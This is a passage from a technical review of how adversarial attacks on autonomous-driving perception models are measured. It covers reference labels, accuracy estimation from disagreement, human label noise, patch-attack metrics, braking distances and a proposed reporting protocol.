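The first term counts errors that the two models share, which make the tested model look better than it is. The second counts errors that only the reference makes, which make the tested model look worse. If the tested model serves as its own reference, the first term includes every stable error and the second is zero, so the difference is S − R, as before.

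*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that these errors can even reverse a ranking on tasks with two classes. Suppose the reference is right on 80 of 100 images. Two better models are also right on those 80, and on 5 and 15 of the remaining 20, respectively. Their true accuracies are 85% and 95%. But a model loses a point each time it is right where the reference is wrong, so their scores against the reference are 95% and 85%.

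The score can be wrong even when the reference's verdicts match the true ones on most inputs. Dorner and colleagues show that if the verdicts match on a share r of the inputs, the score can be too high or too low by as much as 1 − r. At 95% agreement, the ranking of two models is certain only if their true scores differ by more than 10 percentage points.

An ensemble, a group of models that vote, removes only the mistakes that a minority of its members make. If three models each misclassify 10% of images in a two-class task and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on 2.8%. If they all fail on the same images, it is wrong on 10%. Models with similar designs share weaknesses. In Chen and colleagues' tests, an attack on a detector reduced the mask mAP of a segmentation model with the same backbone (the part that extracts features from the image) from 19.8 to 1.5. A segmentation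 model with a different backbone fell from 21.0 to 9.4. These results are for attacked images, but networks trained on the same photographs may also miss the same unusual pedestrian in clean images.

Simulator labels avoid shared errors because they come from the positions where the simulator placed each object. But the score then applies to rendered scenes, where pedestrians may be easier or harder to detect than in real ones. Comparing clean accuracy in the simulator with clean accuracy on a labeled sample of real frames gives some indication of this difference, though vulnerability to attacks may differ even if clean accuracy matches.

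A model can also draft the labels for people to correct. This saves time, but annotators may accept the draft's mistakes, as they may have done with SAM's masks. A tester can check for this by having other annotators label some of the same frames from scratch. The drafts should come from a model other than the one under test.

### Estimating accuracy from disagreement

Some researchers estimate accuracy without any reference. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained the same network twice on the same data with different random seeds and measured how often the two copies disagreed on unlabeled test images. If each copy has an error rate of ε, the disagreement rate could range from 0, if they make identical mistakes, to 2ε, if they never err on the same image. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and two other datasets, it was close to ε. The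 true error rate was typically 1 to 1.3 times the disagreement rate.

They prove that the two are equal on average if the ensemble of all such copies is calibrated, meaning that the share of copies voting for a class matches how often that class is correct. Suppose that on a group of images, 80% of copies vote "car" and 20% vote "truck". Two random copies then disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%. If 80% of the images show cars and the rest show trucks, a random copy is wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, which is also 32%. If only half show cars, the error rises to 50% while the disagreement stays at 32%.

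Nobody can check this condition on new images without labels. Kirsch and Gal (2022) make this objection in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, and add that calibration can deteriorate as disagreement increases, which is when a tester most needs the estimate. Jiang and colleagues themselves found that the match failed for some changes of image style, such as from photographs to sketches. The estimate is even less likely to work on attacked images, because an attack can make a model confident in a wrong answer, and if the attack transfers to the second copy, both may give the same wrong answer.

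### Correcting machine labels with human labels

Machine labels are safer as a supplement to human labels than as a replacement. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine many machine labels with a few human ones. Their method averages the machine's verdicts over the large unlabeled set, then uses the small labeled set to measure how far those verdicts are off on average:

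estimate = average machine verdict + average of (human verdict − machine verdict).

In the earlier example, people labeled 400 of the 8,000 stable images and found that 340 of the tested model's predictions were right. Suppose a reference model also labels all 8,000. The tested model matches the reference on 92% of the 7,600 images without human labels and on 370 of the 400 with them. On those 400, agreement with the reference overstates accuracy by 30 images, or 7.5 points. The corrected share is 92% − 7.5% = 84.5%, and R is 0.80 × 84.5%, or 67.6%. Without this correction, R would be 73.6%.

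If the human and machine verdicts differ on 38 of the 400 images, the margin of error shrinks from 2.8 points to 2.4, about what 550 human labels would give on their own. The gain is modest because the reference makes many mistakes.

If the machine labels are poor, the basic method can be less precise than using the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) therefore multiplies the machine verdicts by a weight λ, chosen from the data. A weight of 0 ignores the machine labels, and a weight of 1 gives the formula above. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the machine's predictions are biased.

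The machine verdict may even come from the model under test. *AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) estimated the clean accuracy of five ImageNet classifiers from each model's own confidence, corrected with human labels. The estimates were about as precise as those from 50% more human labels alone. Sampling stable predictions works similarly, since stability alone overstates R and the labels let us measure by how much.

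Dorner and colleagues prove that when the reference model is no more accurate than the tested one, no unbiased method of this kind can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. The stable sample saved more than half in the example (400 labels instead of 1,070) because a changed prediction is certain to be a failure, so no reference model has to judge it.

Angelopoulos and colleagues assume that the labeled and unlabeled images are independent random draws from the same source, and that the machine was not trained on either set. Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so 400 frames from one drive carry much less information than 400 from different drives. Labels from sunny days also can't correct the machine's mistakes at night.

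### Why pseudo-labels can still help in training

Pseudo-labels have worked better for training robust models. The method in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) used 8,000 labeled CIFAR-10 images and a large unlabeled set to achieve robust accuracy comparable to the best fully supervised method of the time. With 2,000 labels, it came within 2%. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports near state-of-the-art robustness with 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs.

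Training can tolerate some wrong pseudo-labels because the correct ones can outweigh them across many images. With few human labels, the finished model in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* was slightly more accurate on clean images than the model that had produced its pseudo-labels. A test that used those pseudo-labels as the reference would have counted the finished model's corrections as errors.

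### Errors and disagreement in human labels

Human labels contain mistakes too, and some images have no clear answer. In *Is one annotation enough?*, Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues (2022) collected ten image datasets with several annotations per image. On average, 95% of annotations matched the majority vote on CIFAR-10's test images, but only 65% did on a set of pig images. The average can hide difficult cases. Among CIFAR-10 images labeled "cat", the share of people who agreed with the label ranged from 4% to 100%, and some of them looked to most people like a dog, a frog or a deer.

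Even a small error rate in the human labels can matter more than sampling error. Suppose the model is right on 85% of stable images, and 5% of the human labels are wrong regardless of whether the model is right. If the wrong labels never match a wrong prediction, the measured share falls to 0.85 × 0.95, or about 81%, and the estimate of R falls from 68% to 64.6%. Labeling more images with the same error rate would narrow the interval but leave the bias. If annotators tend to make the same mistakes as the model, the bias is upward instead.

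Several people should therefore label each sampled image independently, and the tester should publish how often they agreed. The tester can also calculate a range for R that shows how much the disagreement matters. Suppose three people label each of the 400 images. All three agree on 380, and the model gets 330 of those right. Counting the other 20 as wrong gives R = 66%, and counting them as right gives 70%. If the majority agrees with the model on 10 of the 20, the main estimate is still 68%. The tester should report this range alongside the sampling interval, because labeling more images narrows the interval but not the range.

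In detection, annotators can also disagree about whether an object is present. If only one of three annotators marks a pedestrian in a dark corner of a frame, a majority vote removes that pedestrian from the test. Reporting recall separately for objects that all annotators marked and objects that only some marked keeps such cases in the evaluation.

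## What a safety assessment of perception should require

A safety assessment has to count a stable error as a failure both with and without the attack, because the danger is the same. This is consistent with the white paper *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), which describes a failure as a situation in which a system no longer performs its intended function. A pedestrian detector's function is to find pedestrians, so the assessment should not judge it against its own earlier output.

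### A reporting protocol

The problems described so far suggest the following protocol, which is an inference from them and does not come from any standard. A tester should:

1. Use a reference that doesn't depend on the tested model, and disclose any machine-made labels in it, including which model drafted them and how people corrected them.
2. Have people annotate every relevant object in the sampled frames. (For a classifier, labeling a sample of stable predictions is enough.)
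3. Apply the attack to all annotated objects, including those the detector missed on the clean images.
4. Publish the number of objects that the model got right both times, only before the attack, only after it, and neither time.
5. Report clean accuracy, robust accuracy, retention and stability together.
6. Test every model on the same frames.
7. Include a harmless control, such as a plain grey patch of the same size.
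8. Give uncertainty intervals that treat whole frames, or whole drives, as the units of sampling.
9. Disclose the confidence cutoff, the IoU threshold, the perturbation budget and the settings of the attack.

The counts in item 4 matter most, because readers can calculate accuracy and retention from them. A ratio alone doesn't show how well the detector performed before or during the attack. *Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), which attacks detectors that work on laser scans, divides mAP under attack by clean mAP. A detector that falls from 0.80 to 0.40 and one that falls from 0.20 to 0.10 would both score 50%. Readers can't get the counts from mAP either, because it combines results from many confidence thresholds. To report counts, the tester has to pick one threshold, preferably the one at which the vehicle would react.

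A safety assessment should state what each score is measured against, because even a single paper can use more than one reference. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, attacked the model that estimates the distance to the car ahead in OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system. Their strongest attack produced an "average error" of 34.45 meters at ranges up to 20 meters. This is the change from the model's own clean estimate, so it doesn't show how far either estimate was from the true distance. For stop signs, the same paper reports mAP, precision and recall on a labeled dataset. A table of defenses lists both kinds of score side by side. Some of its distance errors are negative, so they are signed averages, in which changes in opposite directions can cancel.

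### Boxes that fail the test but might still stop the car

Even with human labels, a lower score doesn't necessarily mean more danger. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, argue that mAP overstates the effect of patch attacks in driving, for two reasons:

- **Multiple boxes.** A patch may break one detection into several smaller boxes, such as one on the head and one on the lower body. If none of them reaches an IoU of 0.5 with the reference box, the person counts as missed and every fragment counts as a false alarm.
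- **Low overlap.** The detector may draw a single box that is too small, for example around the upper body only. The person again counts as missed.

Cao and colleagues expect a vehicle to slow down or stop in both cases. They therefore propose the Practical Attack Success Rate (PASR), which counts a person as hidden only if no predicted box touches the person's reference box. PASR is the share of images in which an attack hides at least one person.

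The patch tests covered eleven detectors and nine datasets, seven of them from driving. The new metric, PASR, changes some rankings. On Faster R-CNN, averaged over eight datasets, the patch by Huang and colleagues reduced mAP to 53.39%, and the patch by Hu and colleagues only to 65.01%. But Hu's patch hid someone in 43.06% of images, compared with 26.03% for Huang's. A random patch did so in 23.07%, and the patch that Cao and colleagues designed for PASR did so in 47.46%.

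The two criteria can give very different results. On the Inria photographs, the new patch caused an average of 61.35% of people across seven detectors to fail the usual IoU test, but only 27.54% of the images contained a person whom no box touched.

However, PASR both tightens the definition of hiding a person and counts an attack as successful if it hides at least one person in the image. If an image shows five people and each has an independent 10% chance of being hidden, the attack succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. This explains how a random patch on YOLOv3 could score higher by PASR (16.99%) than by the usual per-person rate (12.09%). Scores from crowded and quiet streets are therefore hard to compare.

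The overlap rule can also hide a real miss. If a child stands partly behind an adult and the detector boxes only the adult, that box probably touches the child's reference box, so PASR counts the child as found.

A box that is too small can also be dangerous if the vehicle uses it to estimate distance. In a simple camera model, an object of height H at distance D has an image height of fH/D, where f is the focal length. Suppose a box covers only the top 40% of a pedestrian 20 meters away. A system that assumes the box shows a whole adult would place the pedestrian at 20/0.4 = 50 meters. Cao and colleagues did not feed their boxes to a driving system, so their claim that such boxes would stop the vehicle is an assumption.

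PASR as used in the paper also can't detect stable errors, because the reference boxes are the detector's own clean predictions. Images in which the detector finds nobody are even excluded from the evaluation. The same formula would work with human labels as the reference.

In a physical test, a car approached a standing person at about 7 km/h. When the person held a blank sheet of paper, the detector found them with confidence above 0.9. When they held the new patch, YOLOv4-tiny missed them for 69 consecutive frames, or 2.3 seconds, compared with 5 to 12 frames for three older patches. The blank sheet is a good control, but the low speed makes the result hard to apply to normal driving. At 7 km/h, the car covers about 4.5 meters in 2.3 seconds and needs only about 0.3 meters to stop at a deceleration of 6 m/s². If the detector had recognized the person before the missed frames, the car would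 have had ample time to stop.

### Which misses affect the vehicle

Braking distances at city speeds suggest that attacks succeeding at longer range are likely to pose a serious risk, although Cao and colleagues concentrated on close range because they consider this unlikely. Ignoring reaction time, braking distance is v²/(2a), where v is the speed and a the deceleration. At 6 m/s², a car needs about 10 meters to stop from 25 mph and 20 meters from 35 mph, so a detector that first finds a pedestrian at 4 meters does so too late for the car to stop.

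Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, measured how missed stop signs affect a simulated vehicle. They printed stop signs with patches from earlier research, filmed them from 45 meters down to 4 meters, and recorded how often four detectors missed the signs in each of nine distance bands. In the simulator, they randomly removed stop-sign detections at those rates. The rest of the driving system then tracked the sign, planned a path and controlled the car.

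The five combinations of attack and detector had average success rates of 5.2% to 71.2%. None of them made the vehicle run the stop sign in ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 mph. Zero violations in ten runs is weak evidence by itself, since the true rate could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence.

The highest of those success rates was for an attack on YOLOv2, and most of the successes were stable errors. The table shows how often the detector found the sign.

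| Distance | Normal sign | Attacked sign |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% |
| 25–45 m (four bands) | 0% | 0% |

Averaged over the nine bands, the detector missed the attacked sign 71.2% of the time, which is the published success rate, and the normal sign 66.4% of the time. The attack added less than 5 percentage points, and between 10 and 20 meters the detector found the attacked sign slightly more often than the normal one. A test against YOLOv2's own clean output would have hidden the long-distance misses. Reporting both miss rates shows that the detector is poor at long range and that the attack matters mainly within 10 meters.

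It is also unclear whether the vehicle always stopped for the normal sign. One table gives a violation rate of 0% without an attack, but a later table, which includes only cases where the unattacked vehicle had no violations, leaves out YOLOv2 at 30 and 35 mph.

Occasional misses have little effect because the tracker drops a sign only after R consecutive misses. If the detector misses the sign in each frame independently with probability m, the chance of R misses in a row from a given frame is mᴿ. For R = 6, this is about 5% when m is 60% and 89% when m is 98%. The simulation removed detections independently, but on a real road the same glare or viewing angle can affect many frames in a row, which makes long gaps more likely.

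Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to work best at the distances where the vehicle has to decide whether to brake. On YOLOv2, the miss rate at those distances rose from 33.1% to 84.6%, and at 25 mph the vehicle went from running the sign in none of ten runs to running it in all ten. The average miss rate over all distances rose only from 71.2% to 87.8%, which greatly understates the change at the distances that matter for braking.

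The effect of an attack also depends on the rest of the vehicle. In runs at 35 mph with the same patch and the same detector, YOLOv5, one of the original attacks caused no violations when the car braked at 6 m/s². When the car braked at 3.4 m/s², the violation rate was 20% with one driving system's tracker settings and 50% with another's.

Pedestrians were at greater risk in the simulation. When the pedestrian wore a T-shirt printed with an earlier patch design, the vehicle using YOLOv5 hit them in 0%, 10% and 60% of runs at 25, 30 and 35 mph. With YOLOv2, the rates were 20%, 100% and 100%. The table reporting these rates has no results for an ordinary shirt, so it doesn't show how many collisions the patch caused. This gap is especially serious for YOLOv2, which detected even ordinary stop signs late.

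### Lane position instead of lane pixels

Lane detection has a similar mismatch between image scores and driving performance. The usual accuracy score is the share of sampled points on a lane line that the model places within 20 pixels of the annotation. A line counts as found if this share exceeds 85%, and the F1 score combines precision and recall for whole lines. Sato and Chen (2022), in *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*, point out that a car can stay centered between two detected lines that are more than 20 pixels off, as long as they run parallel to the real ones. The usual scores also give distant points the same weight as near ones, and neighboring lanes the same weight as the car's own.

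The paper's main alternative metric is the car's largest sideways deviation from the lane center within one second. The simulated car steers according to the detected lines, and its new position determines the next camera image. The evaluation covered four detectors on 100 annotated driving clips, with and without an adversarial patch on the road that was 3.6 meters wide and 36 meters long.

| Detector | F1, clean | F1, attacked | Deviation, clean | Deviation, attacked |
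|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 0.84 | 0.31 | 0.21 m | 0.48 m |
| UltraFast | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.18 m | 0.58 m |
| PolyLaneNet | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.20 m | 0.38 m |
| LaneATT | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.21 m | 0.72 m |

PolyLaneNet has the lowest F1 score in both conditions but keeps the car closest to the center under attack. Choosing a model by F1 would favor SCNN, which lets the car drift 10 centimeters further.

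Sato and Chen also argue from correlations, but less convincingly. A useful accuracy score should correlate negatively with deviation, because a smaller deviation is better. The score did so on clean images, with correlations of −0.57 to −0.65, yet they treat these negative values as evidence against it. Under attack, the correlations ranged from −0.27 to 0.08, which better supports their claim that accuracy is a poor predictor of driving under attack.

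Simulating a drive for every test takes a lot of computation, so a score that needs less has also been proposed. The simulated car uses the detected lines for one frame and follows the true lane center after that. The score is the car's largest deviation divided by the number of steps. Under attack, the score's correlation with the full simulation was at least 0.93 for every detector. Computing it requires the true position of the lane, so it can't replace an independent reference.

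### Scores for a whole drive

Tests of complete driving systems often combine progress and safety in one number. *AD²* (2026) multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for infractions. Hitting a pedestrian halves the score, so a car that hits one pedestrian and finishes the route scores 50, while a car that stops safely after 40% of the route scores 40.

Reporting infractions and route completion separately doesn't help if readers look only at the infractions. In *Safety2Drive* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a driving system called LMDrive received a perfect infraction score in a scenario where a pedestrian suddenly crosses, but it had completed only 2% of the route. Like a constant classifier, a car that hardly moves can avoid certain errors without being useful. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) avoids this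 problem by reporting collisions, road departures, getting stuck and timeouts separately, alongside route completion.

Li and colleagues also report detection scores for that crossing scenario, but their tests with weather and sensor noise measure AP only for the class "Car". In snow, a camera-based detector's AP fell from 0.883 to 0.072, but this doesn't show whether the detector found the pedestrian. The paper describes no attack in its driving tests, so it doesn't connect the loss of AP under attack to a change in driving.

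Some perception scores account for danger without simulating a drive. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses a formal model of safe distances to mark the zones where an object could cause a collision, and penalizes a detector for missing objects there. It states that a good score doesn't guarantee the vehicle is safe.

### Certification and regulation

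Delseny and colleagues wrote their white paper with specialists from aviation, rail and car companies. It covers only models that finish learning from labeled data before they enter service. The main challenges it identifies include probabilistic assessment, data quality and representativeness, and robustness. These correspond to the protocol's requirements for uncertainty intervals, independent annotations and tests under attack, although this link is an inference. The white paper leaves out cybersecurity, so it is not a guide to defending against deliberate attacks.

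To justify counting a single hidden pedestrian as a failure, Cao and colleagues cite FMVSS 127, a US rule on automatic emergency braking, and quote a vendor's web page that describes a required pass rate of 100%. But braking tests measure whether the vehicle responds, so a 100% pass rate doesn't require the detector to find every pedestrian in every frame. If missing a single pedestrian is unacceptable, pedestrians the detector missed before the attack should also count as failures.

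### A worked pedestrian test

In a hypothetical test, annotators mark 1,000 pedestrians in a random sample of street frames. The tester digitally adds the same adversarial patch to each pedestrian and runs the detector on the original and patched frames.

| | Found with patch | Missed with patch |
|---|---|---|
| Found without patch | 560 | 240 |
| Missed without patch | 30 | 170 |

On the clean frames, the detector also draws 100 false boxes, 88 of which remain after the attack. It therefore keeps 560 + 88 = 648 of its 900 original boxes. With plain grey patches, it finds 740 pedestrians.

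| Measure | Result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Clean recall | 80% | The detector finds four in five pedestrians in frames like these. |
| Recall with the patch | 59% | The detector finds 59% of pedestrians who wear this patch. |
| Found both times | 56% | At most 56% are found under every allowed patch. |
| Retention | 70% | The patch hides 30% of the pedestrians whom the detector would otherwise find. |
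| Recall with a grey patch | 74% | The pattern accounts for 15 of the 21 points of lost recall. |
| Stability of the detector's boxes | 72% | The patch removes 28% of the boxes, whether they were right or wrong. |

If the 1,000 pedestrians were independent, the 59% would have a 95% margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Resampling whole frames would probably give a wider margin.

If annotators found another 500 pedestrians whom the detector had missed both with and without the patch, recall with the patch would fall from 59% to 39%, but the stability figure would stay the same.

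Most of the 1,000 pedestrians may be on the sidewalk or far away. Suppose 100 are in the vehicle's path, far enough ahead that it can still brake, and the detector finds 72 of them when the patch is present. That 72% detection rate has a margin of error of about 9 points, even if the detections are independent. The tester would need many more such cases before claiming that the detector performs better on pedestrians in the vehicle's path.

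To estimate a collision rate, which none of these figures measures, the tester has to run the complete driving system, including its tracker and brakes, with and without the patch. If the vehicle hits the pedestrian in 12 of 300 simulated approaches without the patch and in 45 of 300 with it, the collision rates are 4% and 15%. The patch adds 11 percentage points, but the developer also has to fix the failures behind the 4%, which would occur even if nobody attacked the vehicle.
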